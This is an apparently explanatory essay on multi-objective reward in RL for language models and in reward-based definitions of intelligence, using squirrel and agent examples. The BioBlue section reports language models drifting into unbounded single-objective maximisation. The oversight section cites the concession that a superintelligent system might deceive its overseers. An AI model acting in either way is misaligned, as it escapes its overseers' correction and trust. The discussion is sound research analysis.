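Summing the rewards first makes A, B and C look equally good. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that this happens in general, because training then depends only on the total and not on which rewards make it up. Scoring each reward separately favours A because correct answers were rarer in this group. But separate scoring doesn't help if every answer in a group earns exactly one of two such rewards, because the scores then cancel and all the answers tie. *GDPO* overlooks this in one of its examples.

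Both methods end with one number for each answer. Separate scoring amounts to a weighted sum whose weights vary from group to group, here 2 for correctness and about 1.7 for format. A developer who valued correctness and format equally would have no reason to prefer A to B, so the case for separate scoring depends on how well models learn from it.

Liu and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA first tested separate scoring on *tool calling*, in which a model asks other software to do part of a task. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on about 4,000 examples, rewarding it for correct calls and for the required format, and averaged the results of five runs. Summing the rewards first gave 30.2% accuracy and the right format in 76.3% of cases, while separate scoring gave 32.8% and 80.7%. With a model twice as large, the gains were smaller, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for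 format.

Their second test set accuracy against brevity. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They also tried a conditional version, in which a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. These are the results on AIME, a difficult maths competition:

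| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Summed first | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Scored separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Summed first, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Scored separately, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Models learn to write short answers more easily than they learn mathematics. In the training runs with a smaller model, both methods reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Lowering the weight on length did little to change this. With the larger model, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The weights a developer sets may therefore be a poor guide to the model's final priorities. The conditional reward worked better because it gave no reward for a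 short wrong answer. It is still one number per answer, but it depends on correctness and length in a way that a weighted sum can't.

Separate scoring did not always give better results. On two of the five maths tests, the version of DeepSeek-R1-7B trained on summed rewards was slightly more accurate. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to write computer code using three rewards, its code passed a similar share of the tests under either method, though separate scoring led to fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

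Another approach credits each reward to the action that earned it. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. All versions were trained on the same 14,000 questions and scored out of 100 on how closely their answers to the same 3,197 test questions matched the reference answers. With a reward for the final answer alone, the model scored 51.25. Adding a bonus to the overall reward for finding relevant evidence raised the score to 52.64, and crediting that bonus to the particular search that found the evidence raised it to 54.34. Huang and colleagues had used the same tests to make some design decisions, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, go further, crediting each reward to the tokens it concerns,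 and report faster learning and better results on three kinds of task.

These experiments support treating rewards separately during training. They measured correctness, format, length and evidence, so they only indirectly address whether a model with separate rewards is safer.

### Can language models keep several needs in balance?

*BioBlue* (2025), by Roland Pihlakas and colleagues, comes closer to the biological question. It tests whether the old worry about runaway maximisation applies to language models, using tasks that resemble an animal's needs. The model has to keep one quantity near a target, keep several quantities near their targets, use a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance objectives that each bring diminishing returns. It receives its rewards as text at every step. In the tasks with a target, the rewards penalise too much as well as too little, as in Keramati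 and Gutkin's homeostatic model.

The models often began well, but some later shifted to maximising one quantity without limit, even though their context windows were far from full. The errors followed patterns. Pihlakas and colleagues conclude that language models seem to have several bounded objectives, but behave like badly aligned maximisers under sustained interaction, particularly when there are several objectives to meet.

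This result does not clearly support either side. The models could see separate rewards that indicated when to stop, yet they still failed to stay in balance. But they only read these rewards in the conversation and had not learned from them by reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not test the vector learners that Vamplew and colleagues recommend, or compare them with scalar ones. The first version dates from September 2025, and newer models may do better.

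### Which safety claims have been tested?

Some evidence suggests that separate objectives make safe behaviour easier to specify. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley studied agents that should avoid side effects and found that, for some problems, tuning a single-objective agent to find a safe policy was much harder and slower than tuning a multi-objective one. Liu and colleagues' trouble with weights also supports the claim, since a developer could not reliably set priorities just by changing a number.

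Harland and others have also built a working example of review and adjustment, described in a 2024 paper by Vamplew and colleagues. Their agent learns a set of policies and watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of what they want and switches to a policy that fits. This agent had no reason to hide its mistakes. The claim that people could oversee a much more capable agent in the same way rests on argument, as does Silver and Sutton's claim that users would notice a bad reward in time to correct it.

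Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might be skilled at deceiving its overseers and motivated to do so, or that its reasoning might be too complex for them to follow. They maintain that trying to oversee such a system is better than not trying, and that it would be more transparent with several objectives than with one. The claim about transparency assumes that the system acts on the trade-off it reports.

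## What does a plurality of drives do to reward-based definitions of intelligence?

An engineer who can't settle a trade-off can keep the rewards separate and decide later. Anyone who defines intelligence as success at getting reward can't postpone the decision as easily, because an agent's intelligence then depends on how its successes at different goals are combined.

### From goals to reward

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), the computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". A squirrel's ability to get nuts depends partly on its claws and legs. It also depends on finding the trees, remembering the route and noticing hawks, which make up the computational part.

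Bowling and colleagues point out what follows if we combine this definition with the reward hypothesis:

1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.
2. We can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward.
3. An agent that could learn to maximise any such reward could therefore achieve any goal. To succeed at building AI, it is enough to solve reinforcement learning.

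They add in a footnote that solving reinforcement learning may also be necessary. A system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise expected reward at least implicitly, so someone could convert the problem it solves into a reinforcement learning problem. On this view, the number of drives inside an agent doesn't matter. Dulberg and colleagues' agent had a separate learner for each need, but it was still solving a scalar problem, because the sum of its four rewards expressed its goal exactly.

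Step 2 of the argument is vulnerable. By Bowling and colleagues' theorem, a Markov reward can express a goal only if the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms. If the preferences behind some goals violate these axioms, solving reinforcement learning would provide only the part of intelligence that serves the other goals. That part could be nearly all of a squirrel's intelligence, but it would leave out some of the intelligence of a person who has no ranking of justice against mercy.

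Sutton accepts a similar conclusion. In the AIhub conversation, Hanson described general intelligence as a set of common strategies that cover a wide range of tasks. He asked whether an agent that maximised reward in a general enough context would become generally intelligent, and Sutton replied that this was "not unfair".

### One number for every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007) turned a similar definition into a formula in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent also needed a way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would have limited each agent to one, and explaining it in words would have excluded dogs and cats, so they gave the agent a reward signal that indicates how good its current situation is. The agent always tries to maximise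 reward, but each environment rewards different things.

The score of an agent π in an environment μ is its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = 𝔼[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the total may not exceed 1. The agent's *universal intelligence*, written Υ, is a weighted sum of these scores over the set E of all environments that a computer could simulate and that respect this limit:

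Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts four times as much as one that takes 12. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. The main drawback, as they acknowledge, is that no program can calculate K exactly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to basing the measure on Occam's razor at all.

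The formula multiplies each V by a weight and adds the results, so V has to be a single number in every environment. If a hillside gave separate totals of 0.5 for food and 0.3 for water, and a chess environment gave 0.7 for winning, there would be no common unit for adding them.

Legg and Hutter faced the same difficulty with time. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 they are 900 and 936. Early and late reward are in effect two objectives, and which agent is better depends on how much each counts. A discount factor would settle this, but Legg and Hutter wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions" that varied with a parameter. They capped the total reward instead,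 so the weight given to early and late reward depends on how each environment distributes its rewards.

The same device works for food and water. One hillside could reward a drink as much as a nut, another could reward it as much as two nuts, and a third could reward the squirrel for whichever it has less of. All three hillsides belong to E, so the sum includes all three trade-offs and nobody has to choose one. Having several drives is therefore not a problem for the formula itself.

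But the weight of each trade-off now depends on the length of the program that describes it. A hillside whose exchange rate takes ten extra bits to write down gets 1/1,024 of the weight of one with a simpler rate, whichever rate suits squirrels better. About a thousand rates have that length, so together they can weigh as much as the simple one, but the weighting still has nothing to do with what any animal needs.

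Testing an animal this way would also be difficult. Legg and Hutter compare their reward signal to the treats people use to condition animals, but a dog works for treats only if it wants them. The same dog might solve ten puzzles before dinner and two afterwards, although its intelligence has presumably not changed. To keep the reward constant, the tester would first have to know how the dog's hunger, thirst and fear trade off against each other.

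Universal intelligence is also a linear scalarisation, with environments in place of drives. If there were only two environments, equally weighted, a specialist that scored 1 in one and 0 in the other would total 1, while a generalist that scored 0.4 in both would total 0.8. The specialist would count as more intelligent, which is odd for a measure of success in a *wide range* of environments. The problem shrinks as the range grows, and with three such environments the generalist would lead by 1.2 to 1. Even so, an agent can raise its average, and therefore its measured intelligence, without becoming more versatile.

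### Three agents and two needs

Suppose someone scores three agents on how well they supply themselves with food and water:

| Agent | Food | Water | Equal-weight average | Worst need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Y does better than Z on every need, so Y beats Z on any sensible measure. X beats Y on average but loses to Y on the worst-met need. The scores alone therefore give only a partial ranking, with Y above Z and X unranked.

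To complete the ranking, someone has to choose a trade-off. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, then X scores 2 + 7w, while Y always scores 5 and Z always scores 4. X ranks first if w is more than 3/7, last if w is less than 2/7, and second in between.

Equal weights aren't neutral, because the ranking they produce can depend on the units. If the experimenter measured water in units half the size, the water scores would double to 4, 10 and 8. The equal-weight averages would then be 6.5 for X, 7.5 for Y and 6 for Z, so Y would overtake X even though each agent drank the same amount as before. Y stays above Z in any units because it scores higher on both food and water.

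For squirrels, survival could settle the trade-off, but the ranking of the agents would then change from valley to valley. In a hot valley where a squirrel needs at least 3 units of water, X dies and Y is best. In a cool valley where 2 units are enough and winters are long, X's food stores could make it the best of the three.

How much this matters depends on how often scores on different goals conflict. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this correlation in a single *g-factor*, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that a g-factor is compatible with intelligence having many aspects. If agents that were good at finding food were nearly always good at finding water, cases like X would be rare and a single score would lose little information.

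A single intelligence score is easier to defend for comparing squirrels with squirrels than for comparing squirrels with people or programs. John McCarthy observed that a child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates well with other abilities, but the task is trivial for even a very limited computer. He also rejected the idea that intelligence is a single thing that a machine either has or lacks, since it involves many mechanisms and researchers had got computers to carry out only some of them.

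Silver and colleagues have less need for such a score. They expect general intelligence to come from maximising one reward in one complex environment, so they don't have to average over many. They write that different rewards in different environments may produce powerful forms of intelligence with "incomparable" sets of abilities. Their hypothesis is about where abilities come from, and it could be true even if nobody could rank the agents that have them.

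### Does everything maximise some reward?

If we are free to infer the reward from the behaviour afterwards, then defining intelligence as reward maximisation excludes nothing. A stone at the bottom of a stream maximises its reward if we define that reward as 1 for each moment the stone stays where it is. A squirrel that runs in circles until it starves also maximises its reward if we reward it for running in circles.

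Silver and colleagues concede that, in principle, one can choose a reward signal to encode any given behaviour. Skalse and Abate likewise call it "rather trivial" to find such a signal for an agent with fixed habits.

This way of assigning goals also leaves almost no role for intelligence. Bowling and colleagues argue that if a goal only specifies the right behaviour, the only computation left is to carry out that behaviour or restate it in another form. This is one reason they define goals as preferences among histories, without mentioning the environment. A squirrel that prefers histories with more nuts still has to discover how to get nuts on its particular hillside.

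In a 2016 note that Andy Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton considers the related question of whether a thermostat has a goal. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that having a goal is a property of how a system interacts with an observer, so we should think of a system as having a goal when this helps us understand its behaviour. Saying that a squirrel wants nuts helps us predict where it will go if someone moves them, whereas saying that a stone wants to stay put adds nothing to what its weight already explains.

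On Sutton's account, the number of goals an animal has also depends on the observer. An observer can predict the behavior of Robinson and Berridge's salt-deficient rats equally well by assuming a separate want for salt or a single reward that depends on their salt level, so the two descriptions are equally good on this account. Judging descriptions by their usefulness rules out bad ones, but it doesn't always settle whether an animal has one goal or several.

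Silver and colleagues avoid the charge of emptiness with a stronger claim. They propose that abilities arise from rewards that nobody designed to teach them, as a squirrel's memory serves its need for food. Rewarding an agent for every object it identifies correctly would produce an agent that can see, but it would explain little, because the designer has already put the ability into the reward. The best example they give for their claim is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward that was zero until the end of the game, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence.

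This claim could be false, since agents with simple rewards might never acquire such abilities in rich environments. But it would be hard to refute with one experiment, because Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how quickly abilities appear, and they accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails.

Having several drives does not by itself count against the stronger claim. Silver and colleagues expect a single reward to produce many subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing. They also think that whether intelligence emerges does not depend much on which reward is chosen. If they are right, a squirrel rewarded for food and water should develop much the same eyesight and memory as one rewarded for food alone.

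The origin of the drives is a bigger problem for reward-based definitions of intelligence. If natural selection gave animals innate rewards for novelty, salt and other things because of the behaviour these rewards produce, then an animal's reward looks more like the reward for identifying objects than the reward for winning at Go. Singh and colleagues' worm-hunting bird did best with a reward function that mostly rewarded novelty, so some of its tendency to explore was built into its reward.

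Silver and colleagues could reply that fitness was the original reward and that nobody chose it to produce exploration. This reply defends the claim that selection and learning together can produce intelligence from one simple criterion, but not the claim that an animal's learning can do so alone.

A plurality of drives also creates a tension with the usual defence of scalar reward. Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines an animal's drives into one number, but the resulting reward is no longer simple. Survival and reproduction are simple, but the animal receives no signal that measures them. For evolved animals, then, the reward simple enough to explain their abilities seems to be different from the reward they learn from.

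How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on how finely selection had to tune the drives. If a wide range of inner rewards would have produced similar abilities, the environment can still be the main explanation for them. The evidence from Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty agent is mixed, since many different rewards served it well, but only if they penalised thirst. Nobody knows how this result would carry over from a small grid to a natural environment such as a forest.

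### What each repair gives up

There are several ways to define success so that it covers agents with many drives. Each has a cost:

| Definition of success | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reward over a richer state | Every agent has a total, so totals rank them all | A simple reward, and goals with no complete ranking |
| A vector reward and a utility function | The separate scores stay visible | Any ranking of X against Y until someone supplies the function |
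| Preferences as the basic notion | Covers goals that no reward expresses | A signal to learn from and a scale shared between goals |
| Goals of many kinds | Covers the widest range of agents | A common measure |

Keeping one reward but defining it over a richer state changes reward-based definitions the least. Silver and colleagues already count everything outside the decision-making system as environment, including the agent's body, so a squirrel's hunger can affect its reward just as the weather can. The definition has to name the relevant parts of the state in advance, as Keramati and Gutkin did, or the problem of the stone comes back.

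*A vector with a utility function* would keep X's scores as (9, 2) and rank X separately for each trade-off. If everyone agreed on the utility function and cared about its average over lives, this would amount to one reward over a richer state. The vector is more informative when the trade-off may change, because a definition based on it can give credit for adapting. Suppose a fourth agent can produce either (9, 2) or (2, 9), depending on which need matters more. If every weight w between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this agent averages 7.25, while X averages 5.5 and Y averages 5. Giving credit for adapting seems to capture something we mean by intelligence, though treating all weights as equally likely is a choice.

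Bowling and colleagues start from preferences and derive a reward from them when the axioms hold. Preferences exist even when the axioms fail, so a definition of intelligence based on them can cover a person who has no ranking of justice against mercy. But preferences over complete histories don't give a learner feedback along the way. They also fix a reward only up to a positive scale factor. Halving every reward on a hillside leaves a squirrel's preferences unchanged but halves the hillside's contribution to universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's limit of 1 on the total reward is a convention that hides this problem. Preferences can therefore rank agents that pursue the same goal, but to average over different goals, someone has to decide how to weigh success at one against success at another.

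Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would go further than preferences, which they regard as one of many languages for describing goals. They want researchers to consider others, including limits on risk, constraints, logical conditions and open-ended goals. A logical goal for a squirrel might be never to be out of reach of water. In their proposal, reinforcement learning would become the scientific study of agents in general, with reward maximisers as an important special case. They also suggest treating learning as continual adaptation instead of the search for a final solution, which suits an animal that has to eat again every day. Their proposal would free the science of intelligence from the axioms, but it leaves no formula for comparing agents. They list how to evaluate such agents as an open question, and they say that the field has no standard model of an agent yet.

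For animals, defining a single reward over a richer state seems the simplest fix, because needs such as hunger have measurable causes in the body and all affect survival. The case for using reward vectors or preferences instead is stronger for people's moral and personal goals.

### Is balancing drives part of intelligence?

John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open whether balancing drives belongs to the computation or to the goals. Suppose a hungry and thirsty squirrel currently values a drink as much as two nuts. Finding a route to the stream that passes a good tree is plainly computation in the service of a goal, but the rate of two nuts to a drink seems to be part of the goal. If another squirrel found routes equally well but valued a drink at three nuts, we would say that it wanted different things and would have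 no reason to call it cleverer.

But if the goal is survival, setting the exchange rate between food and water is itself a problem, because some balances keep a squirrel alive longer than others. Selection has mostly solved that problem for squirrels over many generations. AlphaZero had to solve a similar one itself, because nobody specified how much territory to give up for influence, and learning that balance was part of learning to play Go well. Balancing is therefore part of an agent's intelligence when the agent works out the balance from some further goal, whereas a balance set by its genes or its designer is something its intelligence serves.

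Sometimes no further goal determines how to balance two values. If nothing settles how much justice to give up for mercy, an intelligent person can still work out which compromises are possible and what each would sacrifice. Since no compromise is correct, failing to find the correct one isn't a failure of intelligence.

The distinction between earning reward and surviving matters most when an animal's drives no longer suit its surroundings. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Answering "yes" wins the note each time, but a player who answers "yes" in the thirteenth round gets shot. A clever player says "yes" and dies, while a dim one might say "no" and live, so they conclude that the more intelligent player can be the less successful one. Similarly, a squirrel whose thirst evolved in a cool climate could move to a hotter one,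 find nuts with great skill, drink only when thirsty, and die of dehydration with an excellent score on its own reward. Its behavior would be a mistake only when judged by survival, and the cause would be a drive the squirrel did not choose.
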